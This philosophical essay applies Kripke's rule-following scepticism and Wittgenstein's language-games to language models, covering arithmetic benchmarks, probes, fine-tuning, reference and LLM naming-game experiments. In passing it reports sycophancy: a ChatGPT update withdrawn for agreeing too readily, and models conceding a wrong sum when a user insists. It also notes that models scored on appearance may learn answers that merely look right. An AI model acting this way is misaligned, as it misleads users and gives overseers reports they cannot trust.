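Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about a speaker makes it true that she meant plus by "plus". He grants that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and that she remembers everything perfectly and calculates without mistakes. If she says that she learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles and then counting them all together, he will suggest that by "count" she meant "quount", which agrees with counting only for small heaps. This is the regress of interpretations from remark 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations*.

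Perhaps a person means addition by "plus" because of how she is disposed to answer when asked for a sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists three difficulties with this. Her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies. She may also be disposed to make mistakes. If she always forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28, the theory implies that she means some other function and is using it correctly. Her dispositions also determine only what she *would* say, not what she *should* say to follow the rule for addition.

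A language model is an unusually clear case for this theory, because anyone with its parameters can run it to find out what it would answer. This makes the theory's difficulties easier to see. The model accepts only a limited length of text, so some sums are too long for it to receive. If it regularly failed to carry, a complete description of its dispositions would include 28 as its answer to 19 + 19, but we could not learn from that description that 28 was a mistake.

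David Lewis thought that addition is a more natural thing to mean than quaddition, because someone who adds keeps doing the same thing when the numbers get large. Paul Boghossian objects that he sees no notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Lewis's idea helps to explain why we all expect 16 after 2, 4, 8. But finding an answer natural does not make it right. The pupil in remark 185, for example, is told to add 2 and finds it natural to write 1004 after 1000.

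Kripke gives up looking for a fact that makes it true that someone means plus, and asks instead when people are justified in saying that she does. His answer is that they are justified if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases and her mistakes look like mistakes in adding. If she says that 68 + 57 is 126, she has slipped, but if she says 5, we wonder whether she is adding at all. This test depends on a community. Kripke therefore holds that we cannot say that a person considered in isolation is following a rule, since she has only her own confidence to go by.

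In *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984), Gordon Baker and P. M. S. Hacker rejected both Kripke's sceptical problem and his solution. They argued that Kripke's sceptic is not really a sceptic. An ordinary sceptic says that we mean something but can't be certain what, whereas Kripke's says that nobody means anything, a claim they thought refutes itself. They also denied that a practice needs several people, since what matters is that someone acts regularly on many occasions, and Crusoe can do that.

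Their reading of remark 201 is the stronger one, since Wittgenstein calls the paradox a misunderstanding as soon as he has stated it. But their account of Crusoe needs something more than regularity, because tides are regular too and don't follow rules. Simon Blackburn fills this gap by suggesting that Crusoe can interact with his past self through the signs he used before. If Crusoe keeps a tally of days, notices a missing notch and goes back to cut it, he is treating his own marks as right or wrong. Whether one accepts this affects whether one should say that language models, which have plenty of regularity, follow rules.

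### The sceptic and the training text

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (October 2026), by Niyar Barman, Omar Naim and Nicholas Asher of the University of Toulouse, applies Kripke's argument to language models. A model's training text takes the place of the woman's past sums. It contains finitely many uses of each word, and these are consistent with more than one way of continuing. Passing a test on new examples adds cases, but the total is still finite. Good scores therefore do not establish that the model has acquired the rule.

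Barman, Naim and Asher consider several replies. One is that training gives the model something like a disposition, because it assigns a probability to any continuation, including those not seen in training. They answer that nothing justifies assuming that new cases are distributed like the old ones. Another reply is that transformers, the kind of network behind these models, can in principle carry out any computation. This shows that someone could program a rule into a transformer, but not that a transformer can learn rules. They also discuss learners that keep a hypothesis, such as "all the numbers in this sequence are positive", until they meet a counterexample. Such a learner changes its hypothesis at most once, but it has to assume that "positive" keeps its meaning as the sequence grows, which the sceptic disputes.

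They accept more of Kripke's own answer. They say that a community holds a speaker to a rule through its practice of correction, while a model under test faces only a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". This describes tests well but doesn't fit ordinary use, where users often correct chatbots.

Past use, on their account, lacks *abstraction*, which replaces particular numbers with variables, and *recursion*, which applies a procedure again to its own result. They propose to test both separately from the ability to get answers right. In one example, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. The model first has to give the general formula, (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*. It must then use that formula to calculate the daily income of a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, keeps back 89 for testing, uses 53 for calibration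 and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is $3,485.

Ten models were tested on 214 pairs of problems. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen3, with 32 and 8 billion parameters, did almost equally well when they simply solved the second problem, at 91.6% and 90.2%. The difference was much larger when they had to go through their own formula, at 86.9% and 72.0%. With much larger numbers, the scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. The larger Qwen3 found the right formula for 191 problems, and applied it correctly 181 times with ordinary numbers but only 90 times with very large ones.

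To test recursion, the researchers wrote out a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked the models to record every step. The larger Qwen3 got 90% of the sums right at 5 digits and 39% at 35, while Meta's Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0% over the same range. Qwen3 carried out the steps correctly in only 24 of the 90 five-digit sums it got right, so a correct sum did not show that a model had used the rule.

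They also trained smaller models on addition and then gave them slightly longer numbers. The table shows how often the whole answer was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | No longer than in training | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 99% | 14% | 2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76% | 0% | 0% |
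| Qwen3-0.6B with column positions marked | 20 digits | 92% | 73% | 34% |

In the last row, the researchers gave the network the column of each digit but no information about carrying. This made it far more likely to continue the pattern as we do.

The plus/quus problem does not predict such a collapse, although Barman and colleagues write that it does. Kripke's sceptic grants that the woman says 125, and his argument would apply unchanged to a model that never made a mistake. The scores also don't show that the models had learned something like quaddition, because someone who quadds says 5 every time. The researchers counted only the right answers, so we do not know whether the wrong ones follow any other rule. If they don't, these models are closer to the people in remark 207, who make sounds as they work that have no regular connection with what they do. Wittgenstein says that there is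 not enough regularity there for us to call it language.

Some of the failures also look like ordinary slips. If Qwen3 made errors at the same rate on every digit, its 90% accuracy at 5 digits would imply about 48% at 35, not very far above the 39% it scored. A person adding with a pencil would make such slips too, and we would still say that she was adding. The same calculation gives about 25% for Llama-3.1-70B at 35 digits, but it got nothing right, which suggests something other than occasional slips. The models in the study are also small by late-2026 standards, and an agent with access to a computer would run a program for a sum of this length.

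Abstraction and recursion do not answer the sceptic. If he can reinterpret "plus" and "count", he can also reinterpret "apply the same procedure again", which is the instruction the pupil thinks he has obeyed. The researchers call their two principles a proposal, not a solution. Their tests are still valuable because they show more exactly than an exam score whether a model does what we call adding. As for meaning as use, the sceptic's argument counts against the idea that a finite record of usage fixes meaning, but Wittgenstein did not hold it. By "use" he meant a custom, which includes teaching people, correcting them and going on to new cases.

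### Looking inside the network

One way to try to settle what a network means by "+" is to find out how it adds, and researchers have made some progress with this. Barman and colleagues summarise several studies that found that language models often represent a number by its remainders on division by 2, 5, 10 or 100. These suit our way of writing numbers. For example, 68 and 57 leave remainders of 8 and 7 on division by 10, and 8 + 7 leaves 5, the last digit of their sum, 125. Remainders on division by 100 give the last two digits, 25, and a rough idea of the size of the sum would then be enough to pick out 125. One of the studies, by Yaniv Nikankin and others, found that models solve arithmetic by a "bag of heuristics", many partial tricks spread over different sets of neurons, and not by a general method.

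Barman and colleagues looked for such remainders in Llama-3.2-1B after training it on addition. They used a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates a given quantity from the network's internal state. At the point where the answer was due, the probe could read the last digits of the two numbers 87% and 98% of the time, but it could read the last digit of their sum only 13% of the time, where guessing would give about 10%. After additional training aimed at numerical structure, the figure for the sum rose to 85%. The model then got 27% of the sums right when the numbers were one or two digits longer than in training, and almost none when they were three or four digits longer.

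A discovery like this helps with the usual question of whether the network will still get the answer right on longer numbers. If it relies on a set of tricks that work up to 15 digits, we have reason to expect errors at 18. But the discovery can't satisfy the sceptic. In remark 193, Wittgenstein distinguishes an actual machine, whose parts may bend, break or melt, from the machine as a symbol of a way of moving. We derive from a drawing of the machine how it is supposed to move, and forget that the real one could move differently. When researchers say that a group of neurons computes the last digit of the sum, they are treating those neurons as such a symbol, and the actual network could behave differently.

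Kripke developed this point in a 1984 lecture, which Burgess reports in *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016). Every physical calculator eventually breaks down, and none can handle all numbers. It doesn't help to say that a calculator multiplies because it would give the product if it did not malfunction. "Malfunction" means not doing what it is supposed to do, and we can't learn what that is from physics. The same device might be working perfectly as a *nultiplier*, which gives the product for numbers below some enormous limit and zero above it. We don't notice the problem with a pocket calculator because people designed it to multiply. If it had fallen from the sky, we would have only the device and various programs to compare it with. Edward Stabler argues in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987) that the usual definition of physical computation survives Kripke's objection and does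 not become circular.

A neural network is an intermediate case between the calculator and the thing from the sky. The engineers wanted sums, so 28 is a wrong answer to 19 + 19, but nobody designed the steps the network uses to get there. If it works by a bag of heuristics, these are not a faulty version of some intended procedure, and they count as good or bad only by the answers they produce.

Remark 200 suggests a related doubt about probes. Wittgenstein imagines people in a tribe that knows no games, who yell and stamp their feet in a way that suitable rules could translate into a game of chess. He asks what right we would have to say that they were playing. A probe is a translation rule of this sort. It can find the last digit of a sum in the network's state, but this does not show that the network is adding. Our reason for saying that it adds is that it writes "125" after "68 + 57 =",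 as people who add do.

### Drill and fine-tuning

Wittgenstein calls the way children learn such things *Abrichtung*, "training" or "drill", a word German speakers normally use of animals. In remark 208 he describes teaching someone who doesn't yet have the concept of "the same". The teacher gets the learner to find the same colours and shapes and to continue patterns. He demonstrates ("I do it, he does it after me") and influences the learner by agreement, rejection, expectation and encouragement. The teacher never explains a word by means of itself. Wittgenstein adds that the teacher communicates no less than he knows himself.

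Fine-tuning resembles the teaching Wittgenstein describes. Developers teach the network with examples and scores, and don't have to explain politeness or relevance in terms it already understands. They also expect it to go beyond the examples, so fine-tuning is like the teaching that Wittgenstein says "points beyond" its examples, which he distinguishes from teaching that is meant to apply only to them.

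A model's inability to ultimately justify how it continues a pattern therefore doesn't show that it isn't following a rule, since people can't ultimately justify how they do it either. In remark 217, Wittgenstein writes that once he has exhausted his justifications he has reached bedrock, and is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do." A teacher explaining why 1002 comes after 1000 when counting by twos soon reaches the same point.

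Drill works on children because they already react much as their teachers do. They look where someone points and are pleased when someone approves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Alexander Miller's view that general facts of nature, shared by human beings, all but guarantee that such training succeeds. A network's reactions before fine-tuning come from its design and its pretraining. Pretraining on human writing makes many of those reactions like ours, but the addition experiments show how much depends on design. Marking the columns raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on slightly longer numbers from 0% to 73%, though the researchers had left out everything about carrying. A child who understands columns of figures can see without such help that an eighth column works like the seventh.

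Scores also differ from a teacher's approval in what they can teach. If a computer checks the sums, the score rewards correct addition. If people score replies by how good they look, the network may learn to produce sums that seem right to the scorers. Unless somebody else checks the scorers, they have the same problem as a group that Wittgenstein's diary-keeper has alone, which is that they have no way to distinguish being right from seeming right.

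### Whose standard

The teacher's corrections are finite too, so human correction can't supply the fact that Kripke's sceptic wanted. But it does give outputs a place in a practice where 1004 counts as wrong. Fenoglio argues that a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following it means belonging to a practice in which others evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, similarly hold that a machine would have to acquire the meaning of symbols by interacting with others who use them. People do correct what chatbots write, so Fenoglio's argument depends on the further claim that the standard they apply is theirs and not the model's.

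A pocket calculator that shows 28 for 19 + 19 is wrong by our standard and clearly has none of its own. Burgess remarks that you can ask a person whether they are multiplying or nultiplying, but you cannot ask a machine. One can now ask a language model, and it will say that it is multiplying. To the sceptic, this is one more string of words to interpret, but he says the same when a person answers. If we set scepticism aside, the answer counts for something as long as the model sticks to it. Suppose a model writes 28 for 19 + 19, a user asks it to check, and it says that it forgot to carry and writes 38. It has then found its own output wrong by a standard that it learned from us, as a child does.

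Suppose instead that the user insists on 28 and the model apologises and agrees. Its earlier correction now looks less like holding itself to a rule than like giving the reply that seemed called for. Children also give in to insistent adults, but we expect them to grow out of it, and we don't say a child has mastered addition if anyone can talk her out of a sum. So whether a model is wrong by its own standard depends partly on how firmly it keeps to what it has said, which is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between arithmetic and, say, what counts as a tidy folder. Whether the model has *undertaken* to be right, as Brandom's speakers do when they keep score of one another's commitments, is a further question.

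Taken alone, Kripke's argument applies equally to models and people. If no fact about the woman makes it true that she means plus, a network is no worse off for lacking such a fact, and a critic who uses quus against models has to accept the same result for every human speaker considered individually. Blackburn argues that the community is no better off. Its members' dispositions are also finite, their agreement on all the sums they will ever do fits plus and some larger-scale version of quus equally well, and whatever seems right to all of them together is right. If he is correct, either the sceptic's argument succeeds against models, individuals and communities alike or, as Baker and Hacker think, the sceptic has asked for something nobody needs.

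The comparison between a person and a model therefore has to be based on what each does within a practice. A woman alone in a mountain hut can add up her supplies, find that she has miscounted the tins and count them again. If she has the rule wrong, somebody in the village shop will tell her when she comes down.

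## Whether a model can belong to a community of speakers

The people in the village shop can correct the woman because she is one of them, and nobody would ask how she came to belong. She learned her words from people who had learned them from others. She changes her mind when someone shows her a mistake, and she points out other people's mistakes. She may also go hungry if she miscounts the tins. A language model has some of these features but not all of them, so we do have to ask whether and how it could belong.

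Writers disagree about what someone needs to belong to a community of speakers. Philosophers who think that a word refers to something because of its history care most about where a speaker got her words. Kripke's answer to his own sceptic requires her to agree with other people often enough. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, also requires her to be able to challenge a correction and to correct others. Fenoglio holds that she must answer for what she says, and defenders of the form-of-life view hold that she must have a life in which things can go badly for her.

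### Words with a history

Models' strongest claim to belong to a community of speakers is that nearly all their words come from people. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, make the case with a student called Luke, who has heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from one sentence, which says that Peano proved arithmetic is incomplete. In fact Kurt Gödel proved it. When Luke texts this to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though the one thing he believes about Peano is true only of Gödel. His message is about Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano, whereas an ant's accidental trail in the sand isn't about anyone.

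This view, *externalism*, comes from Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam pointed out that someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still says something false if he points at an elm and calls it a beech, because he relies on people who know about trees to settle what the word applies to. If people can refer to things they know so little about, a model's lack of experience with apples is no reason to deny that "apple" in its output refers to apples. Its training text consists of words that people used to refer to things, and the words have that history even if the model has no access to it. Mandelkern and Linzen think the remaining question is whether the model is part of the speech community. They leave it open, though they think the ordinary way chatbots converse counts in favour of including them.

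A parrot that has picked up the name "Peano" from a logician is connected to Peano by a historical chain, and so is a printed book that contains the name. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, accept that names in books refer through such chains. The name "Shakespeare" on page 131 of the 1,004th copy of a biography refers to the poet, and it would still refer to him on a photocopy made by accident when the page blew into a faulty copier. They call such reference *derivative* because it depends on what the biographer did. A word can therefore refer even if the thing that produced it, such as the copier, does not refer to anything or speak English, so a historical link to a name's bearer is not enough to make something a member of a community of speakers.

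Unlike a copier, a model writes new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another name from its texts and prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the program keeps the structure of a sentence that a person wrote. A program that drew words at random might also print the original words about Shakespeare by luck, but they think the result would not be a sentence, even though each word would have its meaning.

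Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that nobody can borrow a name without intending to. They quote Kripke's example of a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides it would suit his pet aardvark. He got the word from other people but does not use it for the French emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that some such intention may be necessary but think it would have to be very slight, since small children use names successfully without any idea of a speech community. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Patrick Butlin holds that models defer to people simply by adjusting their use of words to human usage in training. But pretraining adjusts a network to misprints as well as to the rest of the text, whereas Luke would treat a misprint as a mistake if his teacher pointed it out.

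Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language, English\*, with the grammar of English but quite different meanings. If the texts in English\* had the same statistical properties as ours, a model trained on them would have the same parameters and produce the same sentences. They conclude that models are not sensitive to whether their output can be understood. An externalist need not be troubled by this. In Putnam's best-known example, people on a distant planet use the word "water" for a liquid that looks and tastes like ours but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, nothing in their heads or ours distinguished the two liquids, but their word still referred to their liquid and ours to ours.

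The argument has continued in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, uses Kripke's theory to argue that the names models use refer to their usual bearers, while Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, considers it needlessly controversial to rely on that theory. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names are connected to human chains of communication, but allows that its sentences can be true or false. One can therefore hold that a chatbot's sentences are about the world without deciding whether the chatbot belongs to a community of speakers.

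Lederman and Mahowald add a harder case, in which models use new names for new things. Suppose an agent creates a file, names it "Harbour plan", and mentions it in a report, and the user asks for changes to the Harbour plan. The name cannot have inherited its reference from the training text, because nobody had used it for that file. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the simplest explanation attributes beliefs, desires and intentions to the model. For philosophers who think that a system has such states whenever attributing them explains its behaviour well, this is evidence that models have them. Starting a name is not enough, since a camera that numbers its photographs also starts names that people go on to use. But unlike a camera, the agent can keep using its name, explain why it chose it, and give it up if the user prefers another.

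### Conforming to norms and taking part in them

Schlangen, a computational linguist at Potsdam, distinguishes conforming to a norm from participating in it. He asked GPT-3 to describe green and then red, and it answered sensibly. When he held two objects up to the screen and asked which was green, it repeated its description of green. He calls this a "profoundly unfair test", since the program couldn't see. But he does not think a camera would be enough to make it a participant in the norm.

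In Schlangen's main example, someone facing a friend looks past him and says, "There is a tiger." The speaker ought then to believe that there is a four-legged animal there, and other people may hold her to that. They can challenge her by saying that the norm does not apply here, because the animal is only Schlangen's oversized cat Tibby, or they can question the norm itself by asking, "Says who?" A program that gives pictures the right captions conforms to the norm, but to participate in it, a speaker must also be able to offer the norm as a reason, ask others for their reasons, and dispute what they say.

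People constantly repair misunderstandings and negotiate what words mean. Schlangen cites a study of children between a year and eighteen months old, in which about half of their attempts to communicate led to some repair of a misunderstanding. Another study, of conversations in several languages, found an attempt at repair about once every 1.4 minutes. Two people who repeatedly need to talk about the same thing will settle on a name for it that holds between them. Disagreements over what a word covers occasionally reach a court. In 1893 the US Supreme Court decided that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists count them as fruit.

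Within a single conversation, current chatbots can do more than conform to norms of language use, which Schlangen wrote in 2022 was all that existing systems could do. If a user objects that a tomato is a fruit, a chatbot can answer that this depends on whether a botanist or a cook is asking, and it can ask which the user has in mind. If the user and the chatbot agree to call one version of a letter "the blue draft", the chatbot can keep using the name and point out when the user mixes up the drafts.

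A user's corrections have less effect on a chatbot after the conversation ends. ChatGPT and several other chatbots can save notes about a user and add them to the text of later conversations, so a correction may last for months, but only for that user. If a thousand Italians each tell a chatbot that a certain word sounds old-fashioned, it will still use the word with the next Italian, unless the developers use those conversations to train a new model. By contrast, a person corrected by the village shopkeeper will speak differently to everybody else in the village.

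Chatbots can also dispute a correction, but they sometimes give in too easily. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had made the chatbot too eager to agree with people. A speaker who accepts every correction is as hard to reason with as one who accepts none, because whether the correction is right makes no difference to either. This makes Schlangen's requirement demanding, since a speaker must both give way to good objections and resist bad ones to meet it.

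### A naming game among language models

Schlangen's examples all involve people, but models can also settle on names with one another. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this with the *naming game* in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They cite the *Philosophical Investigations* for the idea that repeated interactions lead two players to agree.

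Each population usually had 24 agents, all running on the same model. At each step the program picked two agents at random, and each chose a name from the same ten letters without knowing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent received a record of its last five rounds, with its own choice, its partner's choice and the points. The instructions described a game between two players who each wanted as many points as possible, and did not mention a population. The program shuffled the list of letters every time, so that no letter gained from its position.

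The researchers used three of Meta's models, Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Sonnet. At first the agents seldom matched, and several letters were about equally popular. Then one letter quickly spread until every agent used it. This happened by the fifteenth round across the population with every model except Llama 2, the oldest. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, at about the same speed, and so did populations choosing from all 26 letters.

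When the whole alphabet was available, the populations always settled on "A", which individual agents already preferred at the start. But populations also favoured particular letters when the agents had no initial preference. To find out why, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 only Q and M. In the first round, agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is no more than chance. Agents almost always kept their letter after matching their partner and switched after failing to match. After two failures, however, an agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third round M was ahead by 56% to 44%, and each success with M then made the next more likely. Testing a single agent in its first round would not have revealed this bias.

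Finally, the researchers took populations that had long agreed on one of two letters and added agents that always played the other. The rest of the population switched only when there were enough of these committed agents, and a smaller number had no lasting effect. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was favoured. In a population of 48 Llama 3 agents, one committed agent (2%) was enough. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. In a similar laboratory experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

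### Whether the agents had norms

Fenoglio denies that the agents in this experiment formed norms. He calls their conventions stabilised patterns and says they can count as norms only if people take them up when overseeing or evaluating the system.

*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) gives three signs that a regular way of using words has become a norm. People correct departures from it, they expect it of one another and know that others expect it of them, and someone writes it into templates, style guides or teaching materials. The naming game run by Ashery and colleagues shows at most part of the second sign. The agents choose a letter by predicting what their partners will choose, but they have no way to tell another agent that it has used the wrong letter. The penalty doesn't show which agent was wrong either, because an agent that keeps to the convention and one that breaks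 it both lose 50 points when they meet. When one Llama 3 agent that would not change its letter converted the other 47, none of them could object. Ashery and colleagues mention that agents sometimes accepted a loss to reduce their partner's score, but this was rivalry, not punishment for breaking the convention.

So Fenoglio is right about this experiment, although his reason is doubtful. Suppose the agents could message each other after a failed round, and they began to reproach any agent that had departed from the usual letter, ask for its reasons, and refuse to play with it again. They would then be correcting one another, even if nobody ever read the messages. Children are bound by the playground rules they make up, even when no adult hears about them. Fenoglio could answer that children already belong to human practice. But then he is objecting that the agents are not human participants,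 which is the point in dispute, and the lack of human readers adds nothing to the objection. A better reason is that these agents could not hold one another to anything, and a different experiment could change that.

The letters in the naming game also lack a use. When Wittgenstein's builder calls "Slab!", his assistant brings one, but when two agents both say "M", the only result is that they score points. The two agents in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* are closer to the builders in this respect. They develop their signals from nothing through reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour to earn more reward. They have seven signals and ten steps to complete a task, and each agent observes only its own state but needs to know its partner's. After training, they use the signals mainly to tell each other their states.

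The environment also returned an echo of each agent's message, which sometimes differed from what the agent had meant to send. The agents learned to detect the difference, though nobody had built in a mechanism for this. To check that they were not merely reading a labelled input, the researchers also ran versions with an echo from a different episode, or with both agents' messages arriving unlabelled and in random order. An agent that notices that the wrong signal has gone out is doing something like noticing a slip of the tongue. But neither agent ever tells the other that it has used a signal wrongly, and only the reward makes one way of signalling better than another.

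In remark 206, Wittgenstein imagines an explorer in a country whose language is completely unknown to him, and asks when the explorer would say that the people there give orders, obey them or rebel against them. He answers that we use shared human behaviour to interpret an unknown language. Researchers have much less to go on with the two agents, whose only behaviour is performing a simple task. But unlike chatbots, the agents have signals that mean something because of what they themselves did with them. If the agents belong to a community of speakers, they are its only members.

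### When people pick up a model's words

Chatbots learn their words from people, and some of those words return to human writing and speech. Liapis and Panagopoulos collect the evidence. At least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024 were processed with a language model. Models may have substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text of reviews for several large artificial intelligence conferences, and had done the same to about 14% of the text of United Nations press releases by late 2024. These figures show that models write a good deal for people, but not that people now write or speak differently themselves. A study by Yakura and others comes closer to showing that. It found that words typical of chatbots have become more frequent in unscripted speech since ChatGPT's release, and that people start to use a chatbot's words after brief exposure to them.

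People also react against such words. Use of "delve" in the abstracts of scientific preprints fell sharply after the word became known as a mark of ChatGPT's writing. The influence is uneven. In one experiment, a program's writing suggestions moved the style of Indian participants towards that of Western writers.

Liapis and Panagopoulos use the term *recursive semantic normalization* for a process in which a model produces wordings based on what people have written, people adopt some of them, and later speakers and models learn partly from the adopted wordings. In their example, teachers use a chatbot's phrases for marking criteria, then reuse them in other classes, and finally mark students down for writing differently. The phrases are norms by then, but teachers and schools have made them so, and Liapis and Panagopoulos give the machine no authority of its own. They also admit that the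 evidence so far is mostly about how often people use certain words. The meaning of "delve" has not changed, for example, and nobody has yet shown that models have changed a concept.

Even a deeper influence would not make a model a member of the community it influenced. English took the word "restaurant" from French, but supplying it did not make the French speakers of English. Dictionaries and spelling checkers have changed how millions of people write without becoming members of their communities. Membership does not require wide influence either, since a two-year-old belongs to a community of speakers although hardly anyone outside her family has picked up a word from her.

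The naming game suggests that a speaker's influence can even be evidence against its membership in the community. The committed agents prevailed because they never adapted to anybody. A chatbot is less rigid, since it adapts to the person it is talking to, but it brings the same habits of wording to the next person. It may therefore influence human language partly because ordinary corrections do not change those habits.

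A series of models is more responsive to people than any single model. People complain about a mannerism, developers train the next model to avoid it, and the new model learns from text that includes people's latest habits, some of which they picked up from the old model. Over several years, people and models can each adjust their wording to the other's. But the developers decide which text to use and which complaints to act on, so a person who corrects a chatbot's English is in effect making a suggestion to its developers.

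### Having something to lose

People who use words wrongly can suffer for it. A nurse who confuses two drug names may harm a patient and lose her job, and a newcomer who misunderstands a joke may be left out. Like Fenoglio, Schlangen thinks that people have to answer for what a system says, because the system cannot "suffer the consequences". The naming-game agents lose points, but the points are numbers in a text, and a low score changes only what the agent is likely to choose next.

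Whether a speaker needs such a stake depends on what we want to know. Mandelkern and Linzen end their paper with the example of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with other people is through a screen that responds to his brainwaves, which he learns to use to read and write messages. They expect most readers to say that he has joined our speech community and that his word "Peano" refers to Peano. The example shows that isolation from things does not prevent reference. But another of Izzy's messages is "Get me out of here!", and readers who count him as one of us probably do so partly because of that message. If a program had written the same messages, there would be nobody in the chamber to let out, but the case for saying that its word "Peano" referred to Peano would be as good as before, since it depends on where the name came from.

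## Whether the two concepts explain what models do or only describe it

Suppose someone tells a chatbot to say nothing, and it replies that it will be quiet. It may be fair to say that the chatbot doesn't belong to our community of speakers, but that doesn't explain why it replied. To explain that, one would look at how its developers trained it. If "language-game" and "form of life" are supposed to explain what models do, we would have to weigh them against explanations based on training, and it isn't clear that Wittgenstein meant them to explain anything.

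### Description in place of explanation

In remark 109, Wittgenstein writes that his considerations could not be scientific. They must contain nothing hypothetical, and we must "do away with all explanation" and put description in its place. He is talking about philosophical problems. He thinks these arise when we misunderstand the workings of our own language, and that we solve them by arranging what we have always known rather than by finding new information. In remark 126 he adds that since everything lies open to view, there is nothing to explain, and what is hidden "is of no interest to us".

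The parameters of a neural network are hidden in this sense, and engineers have good reason to be interested in them. Wittgenstein doesn't forbid this, because by "us" he means people with a philosophical problem. He says in remark 124 that philosophy leaves mathematics as it is, so presumably it leaves computer science as it is too. Remark 109 therefore doesn't rule out an engineer's explanation of a chatbot's behaviour by its training. A philosopher who says that a model fails at some task *because* it has no form of life has a weaker case, since she is using a descriptive expression as a causal hypothesis. Hacker's point that "form of life" is not a technical term is another reason not to expect a theory from it.

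In remark 130, Wittgenstein sets up the builders' language as an "object of comparison", which throws light on our language through both likenesses and differences. It is not a first approximation to be corrected later, like a physicist's calculation that ignores friction and air resistance. In remark 131 he compares such a model to a measuring-rod and warns against treating it as a preconceived idea to which reality must correspond. A metre rule shows how long a table is, but it doesn't explain why the table is that length or show that it should be a different length. Likewise, the builders' exchange can show exactly where a conversation with a chatbot differs from it, but not that the conversation is defective. We still have to decide whether the difference matters for our purpose.

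Remark 122 also recommends finding or inventing "intermediate cases". Wittgenstein mostly had to invent his. A chatbot is an intermediate case that people can talk to, and we can learn about both chatbots and people by comparing them.

### Melancholic euphoria

Beran does this with his failed conversations about music. He coined "melancholic euphoria" for a mood he heard in certain songs, and gave ChatGPT the example of Stereolab's "Pack Yr Romantic Mind". ChatGPT explained that the song mixed upbeat elements with haunting undertones, used words like "dreamy" and "ethereal", and suggested songs that mostly missed the point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made fewer bizarre suggestions, but it struck him as a skilled user of Wikipedia's entries on the relevant genres. He compares these conversations to trying to recover a word from a dream while somebody reads out a list of likely words.

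Beran admits that his question was unfair, because he was not sure he could define "melancholic euphoria" and suspected he would reject anyone else's definition. This put him close to Wittgenstein's diary-keeper. He compares his talks with ChatGPT to an evening with friends. If a friend suggests "Rebellion (Lies)" by Arcade Fire, Beran laughs, asks why not go straight to Ricky Skaggs, and the evening continues. When ChatGPT suggested the same song, he dismissed it, and he eventually stopped trying. His friends cannot define melancholic euphoria either, but they take an unclear remark as an attempt to reach them and try to go along with it, and they sometimes find a song that everyone in the room recognises as having that quality. ChatGPT could press him to be clearer if he told it to, but he thinks this would be a prop of his own making, like checking the morning paper against a second copy.

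Beran is describing friendship, and the chatbot helps him see how much vagueness friends put up with, which is easy to overlook. He doesn't try to explain why the suggestions were poor or make predictions about chatbots. His description of his own evenings is hard to fault, but it can't tell us how much of his disappointment came from the partner and how much from the songs, because both differed. Finding out would require giving him the same list twice, once as a friend's and once as a chatbot's. He also reports an exception, in which an unrelated conversation with ChatGPT led him to the musician Barbara Morgenstern, whose work partly fits the term and for which he is grateful.

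### Steels's naming games

From 1995, the computer scientist Luc Steels built working models of how a language gets started, which he called language games. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes an early version in which software agents in a shared virtual space had to develop a vocabulary for identifying one another by labels and spatial descriptions. In his later Talking Heads experiment, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Naming Game Dynamics* (2020), robots looked at the same objects through digital cameras, invented words for them, and developed a shared vocabulary without anyone directing them.

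In this game, one agent picks an object and sends the other a name for it, making one up at random if necessary. Both receive a payoff whenever they use the same word for the same object. *Diversity, competition, extinction* (2010) notes that failures are common at first and that a shared vocabulary emerges slowly through trial and error. Steels explained the outcome by self-organisation. A word that happens to be slightly more common succeeds slightly more often, so agents use it more and it becomes more common still.

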